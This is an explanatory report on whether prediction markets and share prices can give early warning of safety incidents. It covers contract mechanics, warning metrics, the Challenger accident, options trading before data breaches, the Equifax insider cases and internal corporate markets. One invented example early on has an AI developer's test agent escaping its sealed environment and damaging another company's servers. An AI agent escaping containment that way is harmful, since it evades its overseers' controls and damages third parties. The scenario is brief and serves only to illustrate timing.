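# Prediction markets as early warning of organisational safety incidents

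## What an early warning is and how a market could give one

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events. A contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens by a deadline, and nothing otherwise. If traders will pay 20 cents for a one-dollar contract, they put the chance of the event at roughly 20%. The underlying argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that prices gather scattered, local knowledge better than any central planner. In 2007 a group of scholars including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman endorsed such markets as an aid to public and private decisions. The markets stayed small for years, but by 2026 two public platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, were handling billions of dollars a month, according to a survey of the field in the magazine Asterisk (2026) by the builder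 of Google's current internal market. Little of that money concerns public affairs. Sport makes up about 90% of Kalshi's trading, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's.

Some people nevertheless want to use these prices to warn of safety incidents at organisations. A safety incident is an event in which an organisation's system, product or conduct causes harm, or breaches a limit meant to prevent harm. Outsiders usually learn of one from the organisation, a journalist or a victim, and often late. If the price of a contract on, say, an AI developer moved earlier, regulators and customers could start asking questions in time to act on the answers. Few markets on safety incidents have existed, so most evidence on whether this can work comes from wars, elections, share prices and company projects.

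### Contracts, prices and resolution

A Polymarket contract on whether Company X will suffer a security breach by 30 June would consist of a Yes share and a No share. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of the platform's complete trading record, explains that the pair always costs one dollar and the winning share pays one dollar at the end. Suppose Ana offers 20 cents each for 100 Yes shares and Ben offers 80 cents each for 100 No shares. Their offers add up to a dollar per pair, so the exchange takes $20 from Ana and $80 from Ben and creates 100 pairs. Ana collects $100 if the breach happens, for a profit of $80; otherwise Ben collects the $100, for a profit of $20. Ana's bet is good if the true chance of a breach is above 20%, and Ben's is good if it is below.

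The price of the Yes share, 0.20, is the implied probability of the breach. This reading assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and do not mind waiting for their money. But a customer of Company X might buy Yes as insurance and pay more than her estimate of the probability, and a trader who has to lock up money for a year will want a discount. The price therefore only approximates the probability traders assign to the breach, and the approximation is rougher when the deadline is far away.

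Ana and Ben met through an order book, a list of standing offers where a trade happens when two offers match. If nobody takes the other side, no trade happens, and the last price stays on the screen however old it is. A market can instead use an automated market maker, a program that holds a stock of shares, always quotes a price and moves the price after each trade. One common formula keeps the number of Yes shares multiplied by the number of No shares constant. Suppose a pool holds 200 Yes shares and 50 No shares, a product of 10,000. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total, 50/250, or 20 cents. Ana pays $10. The pool turns her money into ten new pairs of Yes and No shares, which brings it to 210 Yes and 60 No, and then gives her Yes shares until the product is back at 10,000. She gets about 43 shares at an average of 23 cents, and the price of Yes rises to 26 cents.

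In a pool ten times as large, the same $10 would have moved the price by less than one cent. The larger pool has more liquidity, meaning that people can trade more money before the price moves by a given amount. A thin market has so few traders or so little money that a small order moves the price. An automated market maker suits a lone informed trader, who can deal at any hour without finding someone like Ben to trade with. But somebody has to fund the pool, and that person loses money to traders who know more, in effect paying a subsidy for information.

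The last step is resolution, the decision under the contract's written rule on whether the event happened. At Kalshi, a staff member decides. At Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, anyone may dispute it within a set period, and holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputes. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's column on forecasting, collects cases in which traders predicted events well but lost their bets because of the contract's wording. In the best-known case, traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and the voters changed sides several times on whether one jacket counted. The words "breach" and "incident" are at least as open to interpretation as "suit".

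A contract can also resolve well after everyone knows the answer, so the resolution date is a poor reference point for measuring how early a warning came. Fan and colleagues instead use the date of the first public report, the earliest published account that would satisfy the contract's rule.

### Four moments in an incident

Imagine an AI developer that tests a software agent inside a sealed computer environment. The dates are invented.

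1. On 1 March an engineer notices that the seal is faulty. Someone inside knows of the hazard.
2. On 10 March the agent gets out and damages another company's servers. The incident happens.
3. On 17 March the developer's security team finds the traces in its logs. The organisation learns of it.
4. On 24 March a newspaper prints the story. The public learns of it.

Before 24 March, the price can give a warning only if someone who knows about the incident, or can infer it, has traded. The market is worthless as a warning from that date, because anyone who reads a newspaper can push the price to 0.99.

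What a trader could know changes considerably over this period. On 2 March the engineer knows about a fault, but most faults never hurt anyone, so she might value the contract at only 0.10 when others value it at 0.03. Between 10 and 17 March the damaged company may suspect something, but the developer does not know. After 17 March a growing number of security staff, managers and lawyers know for certain. The most reliable trades would come in that last week, too late to prevent the harm. A price jump on 20 March would come ten days after the harm and give outsiders four days' notice of the news story. Other companies could still check their own servers. Preventing the harm would have required someone to trade on the hazard before 10 March.

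The time between these moments varies by incident. An explosion becomes public within minutes, so any early warning would have to come from people who knew of the hazard. A company may keep a data theft secret for months. In some accidents nobody recognised the hazard, so nobody could have traded on it beforehand.

If a contract is settled using public reports, it pays only when an incident happens and becomes public before the deadline. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50% chance of becoming public in time. The fair price is then 0.15. An employee who knows that an incident has happened, but expects her employer to keep it quiet past the deadline, has good reason to buy No.

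A military case shows how an insider can trade early without giving outsiders a clear warning. On 3 January 2026 US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Federal prosecutors allege that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan the raid, had spent the preceding week betting on Polymarket that Maduro would be out of power by 31 January. He has pleaded not guilty. The legal publication Lawfare puts his stake at $33,034 and his last trades on the evening before the raid. Yet traders had put the chance of Maduro's removal at only 5 to 7% for weeks, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Dangerous Trade of State Secrets* (2026). The bet returned about twelve times the stake because the price was low. An insider who wants to make money therefore has every reason to avoid raising the price, which is what would warn outsiders.

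Other traders can undo that discretion. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes professional traders and automated accounts on Polymarket that appear to copy the bets of likely insiders. The Collective had earlier found that more than half of long-shot bets on military contracts won, defining these as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. At those prices, bettors without special knowledge should win about a third of the time at best. So someone without inside information can infer something from the pattern of trades and move the price by trading on it.

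A market could also give an early warning by drawing on public signs. Before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, analysts were following satellite images, carrier group movements and cryptic official statements (War on the Rocks, 2026). In June 2025, traders put the chance of a US strike on Iran that week at 58%, according to a Council on Foreign Relations figure cited by Asterisk. Many regional experts dismissed the prospect at the time, although the bombers were already on their way.

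These are planned operations, though, so some people always know the date in advance. Nobody plans an accident, and the nearest equivalent to that period of inside knowledge is the week after 17 March in the invented case, when the organisation knows and is deciding what to say.

### Measuring a warning

Four quantities describe how well a market warns. Lead time is the time between a clear price move and the first public report. Recall is the share of events that happened for which the market gave a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by the event. The base rate is how often such events happen in a given period, and the other figures should be judged against it. The rule for what counts as a warning must be fixed beforehand, because anyone looking back over a chart after an accident can find a small price move that looks like a warning.

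Platforms usually advertise accuracy instead. Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was above 0.5 and the event happened, or below 0.5 and it didn't. A hypothetical set of 100 contracts shows how little such a figure can mean. Each contract concerns a different organisation and pays if that organisation has a publicly reported safety incident within the month. Six resolve Yes, so the base rate is 6%. A price of 0.5 or more counts as a warning. In market A, every price stays low all month. In market B, ten prices reach 0.5, and four of those ten organisations then have an incident.

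| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 6 | 6 |
| Warnings | 0 | 10 |
| Warnings followed by an incident | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 92% |
| Recall | 0% | 67% |
| Precision | no warnings to judge | 40% |

Market A is more accurate than Market B, but it gave no warning of any incident. If all its contracts traded at 0.06, it would also be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events priced at 6% happen 6% of the time. A regulator would still much prefer Market B, despite its six false alarms and two missed incidents, because it warned of the other incidents.

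The same arithmetic applies to real platforms. Fan and colleagues found that 74% of the Yes/No markets settled on Polymarket resolved No, so a person who always answered No would be right 74% of the time. The Atlas Institute (2026) concludes from a similar advertised figure, 91.1% a month ahead, that the platform consistently offers highly probable odds of event outcomes up to a month in advance. That conclusion does not follow for the events that happened. On unscheduled geopolitical events, Fan and colleagues measured a recall of only 56% one day before the first report.

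The threshold of 0.5 is a convention. A lower threshold catches more incidents but usually produces more false alarms. If the base rate is 6%, a price of 0.30 implies five times the usual risk. A regulator who can respond with a phone call may reasonably act at that price and accept many false alarms, but one who can only respond by closing a laboratory will wait for a higher price.

### The case for such markets, and the doubts

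The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that prediction markets would help the public, civil society and policymakers keep track of what happens inside AI laboratories, because markets pool public information and draw private information out of insiders. It suggests subsidising the most important markets, and cites the replacement of Joe Biden as a presidential candidate in 2024 as evidence that people act on market prices. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* reports that users of forecasting sites predicted Biden's withdrawal weeks before most commentators. This shows foresight about one of the most closely watched people in the world, but it is weaker evidence that the prices influenced the decision, and weaker still that traders would notice a fault in a company's test environment.

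"The Market Knows Best", a 2025 article by Stephen and Raymond Ferris in the US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin*, also proposed using prediction-market odds as leading indicators of security threats, as Fan and colleagues report. This fits the established practice of indications and warning, in which intelligence analysts watch for signs such as massing troops or evacuated diplomats. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* treats the market price as another such sign, based on bets from anyone who wants to take part, including people with inside knowledge. Two decades ago the Pentagon's research agency planned an exchange to detect early signs of geopolitical trouble, but Congress shut it down within days, according to The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence*.

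Supporters say prediction markets have several advantages over ordinary reporting. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues for markets inside intelligence agencies because a price combines information spread across a large population into one number. For an AI developer, that information might include staff departures, service outages and complaints from security researchers, which no single outsider sees together. *Prediction Markets for Science* argues that markets can also draw on information that is private or hard to justify. For example, a technician with a bad feeling about a test can trade on it without writing a memo or convincing a manager. Astral Codex Ten argues that even insider trading, which Polymarket's rules forbid, helps people who only read the price, although it harms other traders.

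The market price is also public and updates continuously, so a risk manager can watch it by the hour and set an alarm on it. *Prediction markets can be a canary in the coal mine*, a comment piece on the trade site Risk.net, recommends that financial institutions use such prices this way. The chance to make money gives traders a reason to look for information, which is why Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* calls on AI laboratories, technology companies and donors to fund large markets on the effects of AI.

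The forum post lists several drawbacks of its own idea. Some information is dangerous to leak, and people who expect leaks may behave worse. Laboratory staff, who know more and have better trading tools, might profit at everyone else's expense. Traders may also misprice contracts on the worst outcomes, since a payout is worth little to someone who expects human extinction.

Outside critics doubt that the mechanism would work at all for events nobody is yet talking about. People with inside knowledge may choose not to trade, out of loyalty or fear of prosecution, and a16z crypto, an investor's newsletter, concedes that a price set entirely by uninformed traders is meaningless. A second Lowy Institute commentary says it would be very hard to reconcile markets inside intelligence agencies with the rules that keep secrets in separate compartments. The markets may also attract too little trading.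 Kalshi's weekly Covid-19 contracts in 2021 drew about $8,000 each, and one on whether German cases would pass 35,000 traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and the contract paid out. Asterisk argues that a story must already be large before enough traders arrive to produce a useful probability, so the price mostly follows the news. Its survey found good evidence that markets help people monitor known risks, but none that they detect new ones. Even when the price in a quiet market moves sharply, The Preamble observes, an outsider cannot tell whether the cause is knowledge, speculation or deliberate deception.

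## Share prices around the Challenger accident and corporate data breaches

The deepest existing markets on organisations are those in company shares and share options. Thousands of people trade a large company's shares, analysts follow it for a living, and anyone with bad news about it can sell within minutes. If any market's prices can warn of safety incidents, these should. But share prices reflect safety less directly than the contracts described above, because they depend on everything that affects a company's profits. A safety problem lowers the share price only as far as investors expect it to cost the company money.

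Within hours of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, traders had worked out which supplier was to blame, but share prices showed no sign of an accident beforehand. Several research teams have, however, found unusual bets against companies before they disclosed data breaches, sometimes months ahead.

### The Challenger accident

Challenger broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, shortly after launch, and all seven people on board died. The Dow Jones news wire carried the story at 11:47. The next morning's *New York Times* reported that there were no ideas yet about the cause. Four listed companies had supplied most of the shuttle programme. Rockwell International made the shuttle and its main engines, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel booster rockets, and Lockheed managed ground support. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity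 of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed trading in the four shares on the day of the accident.

| Time | Morton Thiokol | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Rockwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | $37.25 | $47.25 | $35.38 | $34.75 |
| 12:00 | trading halt | $44.50 | $34.25 | $32.75 |
| 12:36 | $35.00 | $45.00 | $32.50 | $34.13 |
| 13:00 | $34.38 | $45.00 | $33.00 | $33.25 |
| Change on the day | −11.86% | −2.14% | −3.25% | −2.48% |

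At 11:48, a minute after the news, 3,200 Morton Thiokol shares traded at 25 cents below the previous price. Larger trades at lower prices followed at 11:49 and 11:51. At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in the company because sell orders far exceeded buy orders. Shares in the other three companies kept trading, and before 12:10 Rockwell had fallen 6%, Lockheed 5% and Martin Marietta 8.5%. Trading in Morton Thiokol resumed at 12:36 on Nasdaq and at 12:44 in New York. The other three then recovered most of their losses, while Morton Thiokol kept falling. About 1.74 million Morton Thiokol shares traded that day, compared with the usual 100,000.

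Maloney and Mulherin argue that traders had identified the company responsible within minutes, because Morton Thiokol's shares had no buyers while the other three companies' shares still did. The price changes suggest it took longer. At 12:36 Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, was 8% below its 11:30 price and Morton Thiokol only 6% below, so an outsider watching only prices would have suspected the tank. By one o'clock Morton Thiokol had the largest loss of the four, but only by about one percentage point, and by the close the gap was wide. That was still much faster than the presidential inquiry under William Rogers, which took until June to conclude that the seals in Morton Thiokol's booster had failed because they lost their resilience in the cold.

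Morton Thiokol's shares may have fallen further than the others' partly because the company had more to lose if the shuttle programme stopped. It depended on NASA for 18% of its sales, against 9 to 12% for the others. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would account for a fall of about 4.5%, well short of the 12% that occurred. They also find that the company's loss of $200 million in market value roughly matches what the accident later cost it: $7 million in settlements, a $10 million forfeit to NASA, about $40 million in profit forgone on repairs and about $150 million in profit forgone on a contract for which it stopped bidding. The last two figures assume a 10% profit margin, so the match may be partly coincidental.

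Information Transfer Economics (2016), a personal blog, disputes that traders identified the cause. It simulated four companies hit by an identical shock and found the real prices consistent with the simulation. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the falls. Morton Thiokol's fall was more than six times the standard deviation of its daily returns, and none of the other companies' falls reached twice theirs. But this is one accident with four possible companies, and a random guess would have picked the right one a quarter of the time.

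Share prices could have given early warning only if one moved before the explosion at 11:39, and plenty of people had reason to worry by then. NASA had expressed concern about the seals as early as 1982. One of its analysts wrote a warning in July 1985, and that October Morton Thiokol asked for help with the problem at a meeting of automotive engineers. On the evening before the launch, the company's engineers in Utah recommended a postponement because of the cold, and managers overruled them. (Maloney and Mulherin date the recommendation to the launch morning.) On the day of the launch, the stock exchange was open for about two hours before the explosion.

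Maloney and Mulherin looked for signs of trading on advance knowledge and found none, so the share price gave no early warning of the accident. Before the launch that morning, nobody sold Morton Thiokol shares short (borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), and the share price was slightly up from the opening. Volume, prices and short positions had also been normal on the days of earlier launches. A financial newsletter published on 27 January quoted analysts who were bullish about the company.

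Maloney and Mulherin could not establish who brought the information to the market after the explosion. Official records contain no trades by Morton Thiokol's executives that day, but the engineers and junior managers who knew most about the seals had no duty to report theirs. Those who sold in the 13 minutes before the halt avoided losses of at most $114,000 in total, so anyone who did trade on inside knowledge gained very little. Only one newspaper, the *Chicago Sun-Times*, reported the next day that Morton Thiokol's shares had fallen much further than the other shuttle contractors' shares.

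### Trading before companies disclose a data breach

Someone who expects bad news about a company can buy a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. For example, a put on a share trading at $140 might let its holder sell at $135. The put is worth $12 if the share falls to $123, but expires worthless if the share stays above $135. Because a put costs little relative to what it can pay out, it suits people who have information that other investors lack.

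In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Mitts and Talley (2019) asked whether people buy more puts on companies that are about to announce a breach. They began with 4,580 breaches that the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit, recorded from 2010 to 2015. Most were at private companies, charities or public bodies, and only 145 could be linked to listed companies. After dropping companies whose options rarely traded or whose industry was too small for a fair comparison, Mitts and Talley had about 50 cases.

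To estimate how many puts people would have traded without a breach, they then looked for companies in the same narrow industry as each breached company, with similar market value, assets, income and liabilities. A statistical model combined these features into a single score, the estimated chance that a company of that kind would be in the breached group, and they compared companies with nearly equal scores. They measured both open interest, the number of puts outstanding, and volume, the number traded.

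In the two months before disclosure, open interest in the breached companies was about 1.4 to 2.1 times that of comparable companies, and volume was 1.7 to 3.6 times as high, depending on how Mitts and Talley matched the companies. These multiples are converted from their estimates, which are in logarithms. Mitts and Talley describe the largest effects as increases of 15% and 79%, but they calculated these percentages by dividing by the average of a logarithm, which considerably understates the effects.

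Because the breached companies may always have attracted more bets against them, Mitts and Talley also compared each company with its own past. They used the period from sixteen to eight months before disclosure as a baseline and measured the change over the last eight months. Relative to the comparison group, open interest rose by 30 to 38% and volume by 26 to 43%. These smaller figures are more reliable, but they also have weaknesses. The two groups' open interest had begun to diverge somewhat before the eight-month mark, and the gap in volume arose mainly because trading in the comparison companies fell. Mitts and Talley chose eight months partly because the lines on their chart separated at about that point, though they got results in the same direction when they tried other periods.

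Mitts and Talley suspect that the buyers were hackers and people the hackers had tipped off, but they concede that employees could produce the same pattern. The buyers' identity matters for early warning because a hacker knows about a breach before the company does, while an employee can usually trade only after the company discovers it. Earlier research that Mitts and Talley cite found that attackers exploit a flaw for ten months on average before the victim discovers it.

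An outsider can also find the hazard and trade on it openly. In 2016 the security firm MedSec told the hedge fund Muddy Waters that it had found a flaw in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical. The fund bet against St. Jude's shares and then warned the public by publishing the flaw, after which the shares fell 8%.

Later studies support the finding of early trading. Piccotti and Wang (2019), in *Informed Trading Surrounding Data Breaches in Options Markets*, found two waves of it, beginning about nine months and three months before the announcement. The first would fit hackers and the second employees, though the trades do not identify anyone. Institutional Investor's *First the Cyberattack Hits Then the Insider Trading* also describes a jump right before disclosure in puts that pay only if the shares crash.

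Zhaoxin Lin and three colleagues at Iowa State University studied executives' sales of their own companies' shares before 258 breach announcements between 2011 and 2016, and summarised the results in *Insider Trading Ahead of Cyber Breach Announcements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They counted a sale as routine if the executive had sold in the same calendar month three years running, and treated other sales as possible uses of inside knowledge. In the three months before disclosure, 170 executives and other insiders made 807 non-routine sales and saved about $35,000 each per breach. These sales clustered between 65 and 48 days before the announcement. Executives have many reasons to sell outside a yearly habit, and Lin's team stress that their method does not establish intent.

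Researchers disagree more about what happens after disclosure. Lin's team found that share prices fell by an average of 1.44% over the five days around the announcement and did not recover in the following month. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, describes the reaction as short-lived and attributes it to a burst of investor attention. Either way, the average fall is smaller than the ordinary daily variation in a share like Morton Thiokol's, which had a daily standard deviation of 1.86% in the months before the Challenger accident. Even if news of a typical breach leaked fully into the share price, the fall would not stand out on a chart. This is a strong reason to prefer a contract on the breach itself, whose price could rise from 0.03 to 0.90 on the same information.

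### Equifax, July to September 2017

The breach at Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, was far bigger than most, and court records document what insiders did day by day. Hackers had been taking personal data since mid-May. On 29 July 2017 the company's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They blocked the traffic and took the site offline the next day.

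The first sales visible to outsiders came almost at once. On 1 and 2 August, according to Fortune (2017), the chief financial officer sold $946,000 of shares and two division presidents sold $584,000 and $250,000. Fortune's *Why Equifax Just Cleared the Executives Who Sold Shares* (2017) reported that a committee of the board had concluded that the executives did not know about the breach when they sold, though the sales looked terrible when they came out after the disclosure. According to the company (Equifax (2017)), the executives had sought and received permission to sell between 28 July and 1 August.

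Equifax tried hard to keep its breach secret. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, describes how in its *Complaint* (2018) against Jun Ying, a senior manager. The company formed a crisis team under the name Project Sierra and barred its members from trading. A second team, Project Sparta, built the website and staffed the call centres that victims would need. Equifax falsely told this team that it was working for an unnamed client that had suffered a large breach.

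On 21 August someone traded 2,500 puts that would pay if Equifax fell below $135 by 15 September. Reuters could not say whether that person had bought or sold them. It reported that the puts cost about $181,000 and that fewer than 50 Equifax options contracts normally traded each day. By the close on 8 September the puts were worth about $2.6 million. A congressional committee later asked traders about them.

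Ying was chief information officer of Equifax's American information business and belonged to neither project. On Friday 25 August he received urgent requests to prepare systems for a huge number of customers, and his boss told him that he did not need to know why. "We may be the one breached," he texted a member of his staff. On Monday morning he searched the web for how a 2015 breach at Experian, a rival, had affected its share price, and saw that the price had dropped about 4%. Within an hour he exercised all his share options and sold the shares for more than $950,000. The company did not tell him about the breach until 30 August, when it also told him not to trade.

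Sudhakar Reddy Bonthu, a software manager on Project Sparta, worked out in much the same way that the cover story was false. He knew that the breach affected about 100 million people and that the stolen data included Social Security numbers. On 1 September he bought 86 puts in his wife's account for $2,166, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and a week later he sold them for a profit of $75,168.

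A third leak came from a public relations firm that Equifax had hired to handle press inquiries. The SEC (2022) alleges that a finance manager there told her partner about the breach, that he told his brother, and that each brother arranged for an acquaintance to buy puts. The acquaintances made about $35,000 and $73,000. The brothers settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Equifax announced the breach after the market closed on 7 September. The next day its shares fell nearly 14%, from $142.72 to $123.23, and volume rose from about 518,000 shares to nearly 17 million. Ying had avoided a loss of more than $117,000. He pleaded guilty and received four months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Equifax employee sentenced for insider trading*. Bonthu also pleaded guilty and received eight months of home confinement (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Equifax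 manager sentenced for insider trading*).

### Why the breach attracted insiders and the accident did not

Equifax knew about its breach 40 days before the public did. During that time, lawyers, forensic consultants, programmers and publicists also learned of it or could guess. The breach had already happened, and they could expect an announcement within weeks. Ying only had to work out which company had been breached. He also had a recent example of how such news affects a credit bureau's shares.

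The engineers at Morton Thiokol feared an accident but could not be sure of one, since the shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss, including flights on which the seals were damaged. Suppose an engineer put the chance of disaster the next morning at 10%. If an accident would take 12% off the share price, selling the shares short would gain her 1.2% on average. That is less than the shares' ordinary daily movement, so the result of her bet would depend mostly on unrelated news. An engineer who thought people might die would also have better reason to try to stop the launch, as Morton Thiokol's engineers did, than to trade on her fears.

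A contract on the loss of the shuttle would have made her trade more attractive. If she put the chance of a loss at 10%, a contract paying a dollar would have been worth 10 cents to her, five times its price of 2 cents. But she would still have had doubts, and might still have been reluctant to profit from deaths. If her buying had pushed the price from 2 to 5 cents, NASA would have had one night to decide whether the rise meant anything.

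Disclosure rules also affect insiders' incentive to trade, since a bet on bad news pays only if the news comes out. Chen, Hilary and Tian (2025), in *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading*, found that insiders profited more from selling shares once their states required companies to disclose breaches. Their profits were smaller where the laws were stricter and lawsuits more likely. The same should hold for prediction market contracts that resolve on public reports.

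Even at Equifax, the insider trades that the authorities have identified came after the theft. Hackers had been taking data since May, and Ying sold his shares on 28 August, ten days before the announcement. A warning that day could not have prevented the theft, but some of the roughly 145 million victims could have started guarding against identity fraud earlier.

### What an analyst could have seen in August 2017

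An analyst looking for trouble at listed companies that summer would have learned nothing from Equifax's share price. It closed at $139.89 on the last trading day before the large options trade of 21 August, according to Business Insider's *The Feds are looking into some suspicious Equifax trades*, and at $142.72 just before the announcement, a rise of 2% while insiders were trading on the breach. Ying's 6,815 shares would have been just over 1% of the volume on 7 September, when trading was unremarkable up to the close.

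The executives' sales in early August were easy to see because the law required them to report their trades. She would have picked the right company from those sales, but for the wrong reason. Bonthu's trades were not as visible, and he staked about $2,000 in total.

A trade the size of the 2,500 puts would have stood out, but the analyst could only have guessed whether someone expected the shares to fall. A person who sells puts is betting that the shares will hold up, and a buyer may own the shares and want insurance. Even if she had guessed correctly that someone expected a fall, she would not have known whether the reason was poor earnings, a lawsuit, a lost customer or something else. If the contract had named a data breach, she would at least have known what the bet was about.

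The analyst's greatest difficulty would have been the number of companies. Mitts and Talley knew which companies had announced breaches, and when, and averaged over some 50 of them, whereas she would have had to pick out a single company in advance. Their 145 breaches at listed companies in six years amount to about four every two months. Suppose she watches 3,000 companies with an alarm that goes off for half of those about to announce a breach and for 5% of the rest. Over two months, it would give two correct alarms and about 150 false ones, so just over 1% of its alarms would be correct.

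The same alarm would be much more useful to her if she already had grounds for suspicion. Suppose security researchers' complaints had led her to ten companies, two of which were hiding a breach. On average, the alarm would then give one correct warning and 0.4 false ones, a precision of about 70%.

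## Markets inside companies on late and failing projects

A company can ask its own employees to bet on what they know, whereas an analyst watching Equifax from outside could only guess what its employees knew. By 2009, over a hundred companies had run markets among their staff, according to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (Strumpf, 2009). Most of the well-documented ones concern sales, deadlines and outside events. They show how well staff can warn of a late project, but provide only indirect evidence of how well staff could warn of an unsafe one.

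Strumpf traces the interest in these markets to the common problem that executives rely on middle managers to pass on what matters, and those managers may leave out whatever makes them look bad. Junior staff have little reason to contradict a manager who can punish them later. Anonymous trading lets staff bet against a project without anyone learning who did it.

An internal market could also give a more useful warning than a public one. In the invented case of the AI developer, an engineer found the faulty seal on 1 March and the agent got out on 10 March. Managers who saw an internal price rise on 3 March could have repaired the seal, whereas a regulator would first have had to find out what was wrong. But customers and regulators cannot see an internal price, so they get no warning unless the company passes it on.

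### How a company runs a market

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed basic-materials company. An earlier version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies the third company as Koch Industries and describes how each market worked.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
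| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 chosen employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main topics | Company targets, outside news, fun | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

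Google gave every trader the same amount of play money each quarter and converted what they had at the end into raffle tickets. A simpler prize for the richest trader would have given people a reason to buy long shots, since only first place would win. That would push up the prices of unlikely events, which in a market on safety incidents would mean false alarms. Google also published league tables of its best traders, which weakens anonymity because colleagues can guess who profited from a failed project.

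Google's traders traded with each other through an order book. Ford and Koch had fewer active traders and used an automated market maker based on a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. If the market maker has sold *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, the price of Yes is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), where the organiser chooses *b*. With a larger *b*, each trade moves the price less. With *b* at 100 and a starting price of 0.50, a trader who spends $50 on Yes raises the price to 0.70. The company can lose at most about $69 on that contract.

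### Late projects at Siemens, Microsoft and Best Buy

In the 1990s Gerhard Ortner ran a market at Siemens in Austria on whether a software project would meet its deadline. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) quotes a later review of his results. Between 20 and 60 people bet real money, and the company subsidised their stakes. The traders were certain that the project would be late when the company's usual planning tools still indicated that it could finish on time, and the market's forecast proved better.

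In August 2004 a manager at Microsoft asked Todd Proebsting, a researcher there, when the manager's team would finish software for other Microsoft programmers. The official date was November. *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007) describes how Proebsting offered six contracts on the delivery date, ranging from before November to after February. He gave $50 each to members of the team, other developers, managers of related teams and the programmers waiting for the software.

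Keyrock's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a commercial page and so weaker evidence, reports that the price of on-time delivery fell almost to zero within minutes, weeks before management acknowledged the problem. If Keyrock's account is right, the price fell about three months before the official date. A fall that fast suggests that enough traders already knew November was impossible and used the market to say so. Proebsting also told a conference about a market that predicted a shipping date much better than the manager did, according to the blog Bayesian Investor.

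Best Buy, an American electronics chain, planned to open its first Chinese store, in Shanghai, in December 2006. That autumn the price of an on-time opening on the company's internal market fell from $80 to between $40 and $50 in play money, according to The New York Times, and the store opened in January 2007. If a share paid $100, traders still gave the store a 40 to 50% chance of opening on time. A manager who looked only at the price level would have seen roughly even odds, but the size of the fall was a good reason to ask questions.

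None of these accounts reports how many projects traders wrongly expected to be late, so they cannot show how often such warnings were right. Berg, who helped run Microsoft's markets, calls the company's schedule markets "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so" in his slides *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (2007), but adds that the company had too little data to score its markets properly. Yagudin and colleagues argue more generally that academics have overstated the benefits of company markets, because they have an incentive to make their own research look promising.

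### Accuracy and optimism

Cowgill and Zitzewitz had enough markets to measure accuracy properly, though they report averages rather than the course of single projects. They used the mean squared error, the average squared gap between forecast and result. Ford's market on weekly car sales had an error 26% lower than the company's expert forecaster. That comparison rests on 78 forecasts, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Google's markets had an error 27% lower than the responsible product managers' estimates, and Koch's had an error 8 to 9% lower than in-house experts' forecasts. These comparisons cover car sales, demand for Google's products and economic statistics, but not deadlines or product quality.

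Google's traders were far too optimistic about deadlines. The estimates imply that when a contract on a project meeting its deadline traded at 50 cents, the project met it only about a quarter of the time. The bias in product-quality markets was smaller and could be due to chance, but 22 markets are too few to rule out a bias as large as the one on deadlines. A safety manager should therefore expect prices in markets like these to understate the danger.

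The optimism faded as the traders gained experience. In April 2005 contracts on the best outcomes for Google were about 21 cents too expensive, but by September 2007 the bias was gone. Traders with good records bet against the optimism, and those with poor records tended to stop trading. Within a single market, however, the bias grew from almost nothing in the first few trades to about 16 cents between the 101st and the 200th. This may be partly because the markets that attracted that many trades differed from the others.

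Friends of a project's team members were especially likely to bet on good outcomes. The team members seem to have done the same, although that estimate is less certain. They may have wanted to impress management, or they may have believed in their work. Programmers in general tended to bet against the mispricing, which pushed prices back towards the right level, and they earned higher returns. Mood also affected prices. When Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes briefly became three to four cents more expensive.

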